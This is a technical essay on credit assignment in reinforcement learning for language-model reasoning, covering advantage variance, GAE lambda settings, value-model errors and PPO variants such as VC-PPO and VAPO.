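A verifier's scores don't have an arbitrary level that varies by prompt, because a score of 1 always means a correct answer. But prompts still differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. With a shared baseline of 0.5, a correct answer to either problem has an advantage of +0.5. If each prompt's baseline is instead the policy's success rate on that prompt, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.1 on the easy problem and +0.9 on the hard one.

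## Why does one final reward make advantage estimates noisy?

Subtracting a prompt's success rate from the reward corrects for the prompt's difficulty, but it doesn't show which tokens made a response succeed or fail. Every token in a successful response still gets the same credit, including the ones that had no effect.

An estimate is biased if its average over very many rollouts differs from the true value, and it has high variance if individual estimates scatter widely around that average. The final reward alone gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, but that estimate can have high variance.

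### Why the final reward is right on average

Suppose each token $y_k$ has a true reward $r_k$, and the final reward is the sum of these. A token can't affect earlier rewards, so its ideal multiplier would exclude them. Using the final reward includes them, which adds $C_t = r_1 + \dots + r_{t-1}$ to the multiplier of token $t$. But the prefix determines $C_t$ before the policy chooses $y_t$, so $C_t$ drops out of the expected gradient, just as a baseline does. Applying the final reward to every token therefore gives the same expected gradient as using the true token rewards.

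He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, turn this into what they call the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. Their premise is that a response's score is the sum, possibly discounted, of true token rewards that nobody knows. They add the earlier rewards to each token's multiplier, which is harmless on average. The multiplier then becomes the expected score of a complete response $y'$ that starts with the same tokens, up to and including $y_t$:

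$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y') \,\big|\, y'_{\le t} = y_{\le t}\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This formula uses only the scores of complete responses, so a developer can estimate it without token rewards. Sampling many completions from each prefix would give a good estimate of the inner average, but most algorithms, including GRPO, use the score of the one response they already have. GRPO replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. He et al. accept that using one score leaves "an apparent margin of error", but the estimate is still unbiased. They conclude that response-level rewards are enough and that developers can concentrate on improving the model that assigns them.

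The theorem is correct for the plain policy gradient, but it shows less than the title suggests because it doesn't recover the token rewards. Two tokens might earn 0.3 and 0.7, or 1 and 0, and the response scores 1 either way. The theorem also assumes that the response's score equals the sum of its token rewards, which can be false. If a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, a verifier gives it 1, but the true rewards for its steps would presumably add up to less. Training on the verifier's score then optimises something other than the sum of those rewards.

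He and colleagues define an algorithm as capable of "token-level modeling" if its gradient estimate is unbiased. The biggest gap in this definition is variance, because an estimate that needs a million responses to be accurate would still qualify. They discuss variance separately, and predict that PPO's baseline, which changes over the course of a response, will give smoother gradients than a single baseline per prompt.

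In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) corrects his earlier claim that treating each token as a separate action increases variance. He points out that with one reward at the end, the token-level and whole-response estimators are identical, because both multiply every token's gradient by the same number.

### One decisive token among a thousand

Suppose a response has $T$ tokens, and the policy chooses each one independently from two equally likely options. Only one token affects the reward, which is 1 if the policy chooses the first option there and 0 if it chooses the second. The baseline is the true success rate, 0.5, so the advantage is always +0.5 or −0.5.

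If each token has its own weight, equal to the log-odds of its first option, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight is +0.5 when the policy chose the first option and −0.5 when it chose the second. For the decisive token, the gradient and the advantage are both +0.5 after a good choice and both −0.5 after a bad one, so their product, which is the token's component of the update, is 0.25 in every response. For any other token, the sign of the gradient is unrelated to the sign of the advantage, so the component is +0.25 or −0.25 at random.

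The squared signal is 0.25², and each of the other $T-1$ tokens adds the same amount of squared noise, so the squared noise is $T-1$ times the squared signal. With 1,000 tokens, the update from one response points about 88° away from the true gradient. Averaging over $N$ responses divides the squared noise by $N$, so with about 1,000 responses the noise equals the signal, and the update is still about 45° off.

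A language model uses the same weights for every token, so random updates from irrelevant tokens also change how it handles tokens that matter, in this prompt and in others. If each token had its own weight, these updates would do little harm. After 1,000 responses, the decisive token's weight would have moved 1,000 steps in the right direction, while a typical irrelevant token's weight would have drifted about 32 steps without affecting the reward.

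A thousand tokens isn't long by current standards. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) gives about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 to over 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

In the example, squared noise grows in proportion to length. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this growth to a random walk. Jang says the variance can grow with the square of the length in the worst case, when the contributions of different tokens rise and fall together. This worst case can't happen with a right-or-wrong reward if each token's gradient has a limited size. The gradient of each token's log-probability averages zero given its prefix, so the cross terms between tokens average to zero, and the average squared norm of the summed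 gradient is a sum of $T$ terms, one per token. Multiplying the summed gradient by a reward between 0 and 1 can't make that average larger.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which deals with agents, makes the stronger claim that the variance of the final return can grow exponentially with the number of steps. That can't be true of a right-or-wrong reward either, because a reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

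### What an exact value function removes

The example used one baseline for the whole response. An exact value function does better because it changes as the outcome becomes clear. Suppose token 500 of 1,000 decides the outcome. The value is 0.5 until the policy writes that token, and equals the final reward afterward.

At λ = 1, the advantage is still ±0.5 for the first 500 tokens and 0 for the next 500. At λ = 0, it is 0 everywhere except at the decisive token, token 500, where the value changes. At λ = 0.95, token 499 gets 95% of token 500's advantage, token 498 gets about 90%, and earlier tokens get progressively less.

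| Advantage estimate | Tokens with a nonzero advantage | Squared noise ÷ squared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0.5 for every token | 1,000 | 999 |
| Exact values, λ = 1 | 500 | 499 |
| Exact values, λ = 0.95 | 500, most of them tiny | about 9 |
| Exact values, λ = 0 | 1 | 0 |

A trained value model has errors, and these bias the estimate when λ is below 1.

At λ = 1, advantages tend to be noisier for early tokens than for late ones. The outcome is harder to predict from a short prefix than from a long one, so subtracting the value removes less noise from early tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) instead argues that early tokens have noisier advantages because $\gamma$ is close to 1, but its own formula doesn't support this. The formula multiplies the variance of the reward by $\gamma^{2(T-t)}$, which is the same for every token when $\gamma$ is 1 and smaller for early tokens when $\gamma$ is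 below 1.

With a right-or-wrong reward, a token's exact advantage is the change it makes to the probability of success. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also measures this change in bits, as the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. In a successful response, the decisive token raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, which is 1 bit, and the other tokens provide none. The paper concludes that policy gradients credit each token by the bits it produces. This approximation fails when the probabilities differ widely. A token that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% also provides 1 bit, but its advantage is 0.01 instead of 0.5. Early progress on a hard problem therefore has a small advantage, which noise can easily hide.

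### Most tokens are nearly certain

A pretrained language model strongly favors one next token at most positions. After "the United States of", for example, it gives almost all the probability to "America". Choosing such a likely token adds little noise because its gradient is small.

Li and colleagues estimate the squared size of a token's gradient from the policy's probabilities alone:

$$\hat{w}_t = 1 - 2\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)^2$$

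where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. At a fifty-fifty choice this is 0.5. If one option has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.0002 when the policy picks the likely option and 1.96 when it picks the unlikely one. The average is about 0.02, or one twenty-fifth of the fifty-fifty case.

Suppose the model chooses between two options with probabilities of 99% and 1% at each of the 999 irrelevant tokens in the example, while the decisive token is still fifty-fifty. The squared noise falls from 999 times the squared signal to about 40 times, so about 40 responses give the same signal-to-noise ratio that 1,000 did before. This helps explain why reinforcement learning from one final reward works as well as it does on pretrained models.

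The gain depends on the decisive token being less certain than the others. If the policy also makes the decisive choice correctly 99% of the time, the ratio goes back up to about 1,100, because the policy rarely tries the wrong option. The noise also becomes less even. *From Outcomes to Actions* attributes part of the instability to rare actions, whose gradients can be disproportionately large and even unbounded. By the formula above, the squared gradient can't exceed 2, but for the 1% option it is about 100 times the average at that position, so a few unlikely tokens can dominate an update.

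Two findings suggest that the number of uncertain choices matters more than the number of tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in models trained with PPO, GRPO and a related method, only a small fraction of token positions carry useful signal, even though GRPO applies its updates to every token. Li and colleagues summed $\hat{w}_t$ over each response and found that the totals varied widely among responses of the same length. For the same prompt, longer responses could have lower totals than shorter ones.

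### How much information does one reward carry?

A right-or-wrong reward also limits what any algorithm can learn from a response. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, the maximum. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives 0.54 bits for one success in eight, and at 1% the figure is about 0.08. The text of the response doesn't add to this, because the policy wrote it.

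Several writers use this count to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns from every token of existing text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of training. A reasoning response of over 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. The essay *bits per sample* adds that an untrained model starts with a tiny success rate and passes through many other low rates before it becomes good, so a reward carries far less than 1 bit for most of that path.

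If training absorbs so few bits, it shouldn't need to change many weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tests this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA, rank 1, adds 3 million weights to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. This fits the argument, but it would also happen if the tasks needed only a small change to the model, however many bits the rewards carried.

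The count is an upper bound, and it doesn't measure how useful the bits are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes both points itself, noting that success is nearly always relevant to a task while the exact wording of a hasty online comment isn't. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, builds on this by observing that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that training a model to imitate its own successful responses works less well, even though imitation provides a loss at every token. Its explanation is that the few bits the reward provides concern exactly the task in question, and a pretrained model needs only a few.

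The essay describes the single-bit reward as all signal, though it says the reward may have high variance. In the example, the reward depends only on the decisive token, but the algorithm also applies it to the 999 other tokens, where it adds only noise.

The example needs 1,000 responses mostly because of how the algorithm uses the reward, not because the reward carries too little information. Any of the 1,000 tokens might be decisive and either option might be the good one, so there are 2,000 possibilities, and picking out one takes about 11 bits. A learner who knew that exactly one token mattered could rule out about half of the remaining possibilities after each response, and would usually find the answer within 15 responses. The policy gradient needs far more because it adjusts every token each time and never rules any out.

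*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a toy task in which a model gets a reward only if it produces a whole sequence of 7 to 10 tokens correctly. According to the paper, the bottleneck is extracting signal from sparse outcomes, not gradient variance. Giving the competing single-sample methods as many rollouts as the proposed method closed much of the gap between them when rewards were denser, but the gap was wider with one final reward. Rare success may account for part of this difference, because a policy that guesses between two options per token gets a 10-token sequence right on average once in 1,024 attempts.

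### How noisy advantages destabilise training

Unbiased noise would be harmless if developers could average over enough responses before changing the policy, but they usually can't sample that many. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically sample 2, 4 or 8 responses per prompt, and that even large industrial runs rarely use more than 32.

With so few responses, many updates have the wrong sign. Suppose one option at a token leads to success 55% of the time and the other 45%, and the policy chooses each half the time. A single response pushes the policy towards the worse option 45% of the time. It takes about 270 responses for the average push to have the right sign 95% of the time.

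Repeated passes over a batch make the noise worse. Four passes over the same rollouts add the same error four times, while four fresh batches would have independent errors that partly cancel. If the policy changes little between passes, the total error from one reused batch is typically twice that from four fresh ones. PPO's clipping also stops noise from cancelling properly. Suppose the same first token appears in two responses, with advantages of +0.9 and −0.1. Their sum is positive, so the update initially raises the token's probability. Once that probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping removes the +0.9 from the gradient but keeps the −0.1, so the next step lowers it. *S2T-RLHF* likewise argues that high variance makes PPO more sensitive to clipping and to the KL penalty.

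Dividing advantages by their standard deviation across the batch can amplify noise. Suppose a value model has become so accurate that the advantages have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and most of that variation is noise. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies the noise by 20, so the updates are as large as they were when the advantages contained more signal.

He and colleagues say that this normalization leaves the expected gradient unchanged and amounts to a different learning rate, which is true if the divisor is the same constant for every response. GRPO instead divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt, which changes how much each prompt counts. It multiplies advantages by about 10 on a prompt with a 1% success rate and by 2 on one with a 50% success rate. Zeng and colleagues leave out this division, citing work showing that it biases the objective without improving results.

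Zeng and colleagues also measured gradient variance during training. They split each batch into smaller ones, computed a gradient for each, and estimated the variance from how much these gradients differed. They compared the usual baseline, which is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, with their own, which blends that average with the average for the rest of the batch. Their baseline relies more on the batch when the prompt's own average is less reliable. It lowered the variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% in four training runs. Accuracy in mathematics rose by a relative 2.3% to 5.5%.

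A better baseline cannot account for all of this reduction. With four responses per prompt, as in the mathematics experiments, error in the usual baseline accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. The largest reductions probably arose partly because the two methods' policies diverged during training. A better prompt-level baseline also cannot remove the noise in the decisive-token example, because the baseline of 0.5 was already exact.

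If developers can't reduce the noise, they can take smaller steps, so that it averages out over more responses before the policy changes much. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sets the learning rate from the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. In experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this learning rate improved results even without the paper's new baseline.

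Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that variance causes instability. They trained Qwen models on mathematics, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and 16 responses per prompt. They used each batch for only one update, so repeated passes could not have caused the instability. With ordinary group baselines, training went well for hundreds of steps. Then the gradient variance rose sharply, the gradients spiked, and the model's scores collapsed.

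The team also changed the variance deliberately, which helps test whether its rise before a collapse is a cause or a symptom. Training collapsed earlier with smaller groups, which have noisier baselines. The team's own baseline varies by token position and gives more weight to responses with larger accumulated gradients. With it, training stayed stable even with four responses per prompt and performed about as well as with 32, using roughly two-thirds fewer tokens. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model's best score was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO.

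The same runs showed a second possible cause of collapse. The software that generates rollouts computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the policy, and this mismatch biases the gradient. The new baseline also kept the mismatch small, so its success alone isn't enough to separate the two causes. When the team corrected for the mismatch directly and kept GRPO's baseline, training became more stable on single-turn problems but remained unstable when the model used tools over several turns.

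## How do errors in the value model destabilise training on long responses?

A value model can remove much of this noise, but its errors bias the advantage estimates whenever λ is below 1. On responses of thousands of tokens, these errors can stop PPO from improving the policy at all.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied this failure in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They ran PPO with two settings common in training from human feedback: λ = 0.95, and a value model that starts from the reward model's weights. Accuracy fell as soon as training started, and responses became much shorter. The verifier checked only the final answer and the team used no KL penalty, so the reward did not favour short responses. The shortening had to come from the advantages, and the team traced it to those two settings.

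### Why a reward model is a bad starting point

A reward model learns to score only complete responses, and its scores for unfinished ones tend to be low, as in the summary that Huang and colleagues show. A value model that starts from the same weights therefore predicts low values early in a response and higher ones towards the end. PPO treats each rise as an improvement that the latest token caused.

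Suppose the final reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the policy is right half the time, so the true value of a typical prefix is 0. The policy writes six tokens and gets the answer wrong.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage if every prediction were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +2.76 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −3.5 | +2.37 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −3 | +1.97 | −0.86 |
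| 4 | −2 | +1.02 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1 | +0.03 | −0.95 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

PPO will make the first five tokens more likely even though the response failed. Yuan and colleagues also found that earlier tokens had higher advantages in their runs. They conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and therefore writes shorter responses.

When λ is below 1, value predictions that are too low can make responses shrink because the end token's advantage rises by the full error, while the advantage of a token that continues the response rises by only part of it. A reward offset that the value model hasn't learned has the same effect. The error at the current prefix can't favour stopping by itself, since it raises the advantage of every possible next token equally and cancels out of the expected update. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the value model predicts −2 for every unfinished prefix,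 although the true value is 0. If the policy stops now, the final reward averages 0, so the end token's advantage averages 0 − (−2) = +2. If the policy writes another 100 tokens and does equally well, the predictions stay at −2 until the end, and the current token's advantage averages only 2 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about +0.01. PPO therefore strongly favours stopping, even though both choices earn the same average reward.

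InstructGPT also started its value model from a reward model, apparently without this collapse. Short responses limit the damage because they contain less reasoning to lose and the final reward soon corrects the early predictions.

### How the final reward fades

GAE multiplies the final reward by λ for each token between the reward and the token that PPO is evaluating. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps before the reward receives about 0.6% of it, and a token 1,000 steps before receives a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²³. In the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues studied, the first token would have received about 30%.

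Yuan and colleagues point out that λ = 0.95 comes from simulated robotics and Atari games. Rewards in those settings accumulate over an episode, so their total varies a lot and relying on the value model's predictions helps. A verifier instead gives one reward of fixed size.

The fading affects the value model as well as the policy. Without the KL penalty and with $\gamma = 1$, the value model's target for a prefix equals

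$$\hat{V}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{T-t}R(x,y)$$

The value model's training target is a weighted average of its later predictions and the final reward. For a prefix 1,000 tokens from the end, predictions for the next 20 prefixes get 64% of the weight, and those for the next 100 get more than 99%. If all of these predictions are wrong by the same amount, the target is wrong by nearly the same amount, so training does very little to correct the error.

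Training a value model on targets built from its own predictions can hide its errors from developers. They often check a value model by its explained variance, the share of the variation in its targets that it predicts. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a value model at λ = 0.99 and saw this measure quickly approach 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The targets were easy to predict because they came mostly from the model's own earlier predictions.

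### Fading matters most while the value model is wrong

An early token's advantage can carry information about the outcome even when the weight on the final reward is tiny. If a token ruins a solution and the value model is accurate, the prediction drops right after that token, which gives it a negative advantage however far away the end is. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this by writing the advantage as a weighted sum of changes in the predictions, plus a last term for the final reward.

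With λ = 0.95, the value model is slow to become accurate because its targets reach only about 20 tokens ahead on average. Even if the model fitted its targets perfectly in each round of training, information about the final reward would move back only about 20 tokens per round, so it would need roughly 500 rounds to cross a response of 10,000 tokens. A neural network can be faster because it generalises from one prefix to another. But the policy keeps changing while the value model is still learning, and the wrong predictions affect the policy's updates.

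### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues call their repaired algorithm Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. It changes how the value model starts and how it learns.

Before reinforcement learning, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the value model to predict the final rewards, with λ = 1. The loss drops quickly at first, then more slowly. They interpret the fast drop as the predictions moving into the right range, and the slower one as the model learning which tokens help. After this pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

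During reinforcement learning, VC-PPO uses decoupled GAE, which sets λ separately for the value model and the policy. The value model's targets use λ = 1, so the target for every prefix is the final reward, while the policy's advantages use a λ between 0.95 and 0.99.

The value model can use the noisier setting because it is trained on a prediction problem. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time from prefixes of a certain kind. The targets are then +1 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is their mean, −0.4. Each target is far from −0.4, but the errors cancel over many examples. The variance of a target that is always +1 or −1 can't exceed 1, however long the response is.

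The noise in the policy update has no such limit, because it grows with the number of uncertain choices in the response. A bad policy update also changes the text that the model trains on next, whereas a bad value update changes only a prediction. Yuan and colleagues' own explanation, based on their results, is that regression losses may be less sensitive to variance than policy gradients.

At λ = 1, a response of 10,000 tokens gives the value model 10,000 targets, but they are all the same number because they come from a single outcome. The model can memorise which responses succeeded instead of learning what made them succeed.

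When the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage includes the value model's predictions for later prefixes, and Qi and colleagues note that errors in those predictions bias it. Yuan and colleagues also claim that the policy can use a value model trained with a different λ without introducing additional bias, but their derivation shows only that subtracting the prediction $V(s_t)$ adds no bias, as with any baseline. Using separate values of λ helps because it makes the predictions more accurate.

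### What the VC-PPO experiments show

The team trained Qwen2.5 32B, a model from Alibaba, on past problems from the AIME mathematics competition and some artificial ones, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tested it on recent AIME problems and report pass@1, the percentage it solves in one attempt. These are the results with a context of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME pass@1 |
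|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The methods were about equal on two other tests at that length. VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 49.4 on science questions, and they scored 12.8 and 12.6 respectively on programming problems. The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares PPO at the shorter length with VC-PPO at the longer one.

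The team also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value model's at 1. AIME scores were 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The last score makes the ablation without separate λ hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the λ that both networks shared in that ablation, but the ablation's AIME and science scores are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 for both. If these are the same run, the drop from 41.9 to 29.4 shows the harm from a noisier policy update and isn't evidence that fading targets harm the value model.

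The table also has no row for VC-PPO without pretraining, although the text describes removing each repair in turn. The closest evidence is a comparison of pretraining lengths after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. AIME pass@1 was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the longest run overfitted, but scores on the other tests barely changed between 100 and 150 steps, so the AIME drop may be noise.

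### VAPO and a λ that depends on length

A month later, an overlapping ByteDance team filled the gap. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's λ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

GAE's horizon is about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, so this rule sets the horizon to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length. The paper uses $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives a $\lambda$ of 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000.

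They argue that any fixed λ gives too much variance on short responses and too much bias on long ones, "even when the value model is perfect". The claim about bias can't be right, because a perfect value model doesn't bias the advantage at any λ. The rule is useful because real value models make errors.

VAPO still gives the final reward almost no direct effect on the advantages of early tokens in long responses. For these responses, the reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The early tokens' advantages therefore depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions, and VAPO's good results support the point that a well-trained value model can provide the training signal for these tokens.

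The VAPO paper combined seven changes to PPO, then removed them one at a time. The scores are average accuracy on the 2024 AIME over 32 attempts per problem, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
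| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| VAPO without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Without pretraining the value model, the run collapsed as standard PPO did, and the model ended up answering directly without reasoning. The drop without separate λ values is more informative than the one in the VC-PPO paper. Yue and colleagues attribute it to the fading reward, which implies that the policy and value networks shared a λ below 1.

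These drops add up to 123 points, while the whole improvement over PPO is 55, so the changes must depend on one another. Removing pretraining may lower the score by 49 points only because the rest of the recipe depends on a good value model. The full recipe scored 60 to 61 in all three runs, compared with the 50 reported for DAPO, a method without a value model, on the same base model. VAPO's imitation loss and other additions also contribute to that difference.

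### Does λ = 1 solve the problem?

With λ = 1 for both networks, the reward doesn't fade, and errors in the value model don't bias the policy gradient. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes this setting as standard in reinforcement learning for reasoning. *ChatR1* (2025), which trains a model to search for information during a conversation, uses it with PPO. Yue and colleagues write that Open-Reasoner-Zero also used unblended final rewards with a value model, but performed only as well as methods without one.

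Wang and colleagues used λ = 1 for their PPO baseline, and it did not collapse. They trained Qwen3 base models on responses of up to 8,192 tokens and averaged the results of seven mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | PPO with λ = 1 | VAPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 38.5 |

VAPO had no clear advantage over plain PPO here and did worse than GRPO at both model sizes. This result counts against a general claim that VAPO is better, but the experiment isn't a full replication. The models were smaller than in the original work, and the listed VAPO settings include the length-dependent λ, the higher clipping limit and the imitation loss, but not value pretraining, which mattered most in the original ablations.

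Setting λ = 1 doesn't always stabilise training. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should reach a training reward of nearly 100%. PPO with λ = 1 improved at first and then collapsed. The cause in this case was PPO's clipping rule, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping takes effect, while a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. When the team limited the absolute change instead, training at λ = 1 became stable, but lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again.

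They then repaired the value model while keeping the policy's λ at 0.99. The reward was always 0 or 1, but the model sometimes predicted values outside that range. If it predicted 1.5, for example, even a correct answer would earn less than predicted. Forcing predictions to stay between 0 and 1 made training stable. Switching the value targets to λ = 1 made it steadier and faster, so the second VC-PPO repair also worked in a different setting. The first repair, warming up the value model, had no benefit in this small test, although the team still used a short warm-up in its larger experiments.

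Finally, they compared settings of λ for the policy. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. With λ = 1, accuracy didn't fall but training was slower. A length-dependent λ with $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token, was the best compromise. Slower learning may also explain part of the low score that Yuan and colleagues found at λ = 1.

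### Why the best λ varies

The best λ depends partly on how many responses go into each update. A larger batch averages out noise, but it doesn't remove bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe the trade-off by how closely an update points along the true gradient, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

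$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach, and $\nu$ measures the noise relative to the signal. Lowering λ usually reduces $\nu$, but errors in the value model also reduce $c$.

Suppose a low λ gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while λ = 1 gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. The low λ is better with 100 responses per update, at 0.57 against 0.30, but λ = 1 is better with 10,000, at 0.95 against 0.80.

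Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. All the value models learned from targets at λ = 1, and the policy's λ depended on response length. On mathematics problems, PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$, which relies heavily on the value model's predictions, fell behind GRPO once batches reached 1,024 responses. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1.5, PPO tied with GRPO at the largest batch size. VAPO relied on predictions even more heavily but used 512 responses per update, so its success is compatible with this result.

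The team measured gradients only in simulated control tasks, where it could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, $c$ fell during training when the policy relied heavily on predictions, and fell less when it relied on them lightly. But using predictions only as a baseline (λ = 1) made little difference to scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were within 0.004 of those at $\alpha = 1.5$, where the final reward keeps at least about half its weight at every token.

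### Pretraining can leave gaps

A value model can also start badly even when no reward model is involved. *GRPO-λ* (2025) points out that the policy is already good when reinforcement learning starts, so an untrained value model has to catch up. Pretraining the value model on a fixed policy lets it do this, but only on the responses that policy generates.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, found that the initial policy produces few responses that are both long and correct. A value model trained on its responses could learn that length itself predicts failure. With λ below 1, this error would again push the policy towards short responses. The team instead pretrained the value model on responses from several policies of different strengths. This improved its early predictions during reinforcement learning and sped up the policy's progress.

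They also found that the value model's new output layer initially had much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Developers usually shrink the whole gradient when its total size exceeds 1, so the output layer's large gradients also reduced the small ones that train the other layers. If the two parts have sizes of 10 and 0.1, for example, the smaller one drops to 0.01. The team raised the limit to 10 and started the output layer with very small weights.

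With these changes (value targets at λ = 1 and $\alpha = 1.5$ for the policy), S3AC had a higher average score than a modern version of GRPO on all four models, which ranged from 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. On the three smaller models, S3AC also chose its training prompts by estimated difficulty, which may explain part of its lead. On the largest model, it sampled prompts uniformly and averaged 87.3, compared with 85.1 for GRPO.

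## Can a value model tell which step mattered?

A value model can be well initialized and trained on undistorted targets and still fail at credit assignment. Its predictions may separate easy problems from hard ones but miss the changes in expected reward within a single response that show which steps helped.

For example, suppose the true success rate of a prefix is 0.8 or 1.0 on easy problems and 0 or 0.2 on hard ones, depending on how the response began. A model that predicts 0.9 for every prefix on easy problems and 0.1 for every prefix on hard ones explains 94% of the variance in the true values, but its prediction never changes after a good or bad step. At λ = 1, the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ only by the change in the prediction, so this model gives every token in a response the same advantage, as a single baseline per prompt would.

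### Measuring the value of a prefix

The true value of a text prefix is unusually easy to estimate because a developer can feed the prefix back to the policy and let it finish the response many times. Most reinforcement learning environments can't return to an exact earlier state. The share of these continuations that succeed is an estimate of the prefix's value. Subtracting the share before a step from the share after it gives an estimate of the step's advantage.

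If the policy succeeds from 25% of continuations before a step and 75% after it, the step's advantage is 0.5. The standard error of a success rate $p$ estimated from $K$ continuations is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. For $K = 9$, this is about 0.14 for each rate and 0.20 for their difference, so the estimated advantage would nearly always have the right sign. Smaller effects are harder to detect. If a step raises the success rate from 0.45 to 0.55, an estimate from nine continuations before the step and nine after it will have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

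### How PPO's value network did on this test

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) compared the predictions of PPO's value network with the results of 256 continuations from each reasoning step, enough to keep the standard error at or below about 0.03. The researchers trained two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K). Responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They searched widely for good PPO settings and found that λ = 1 worked best.

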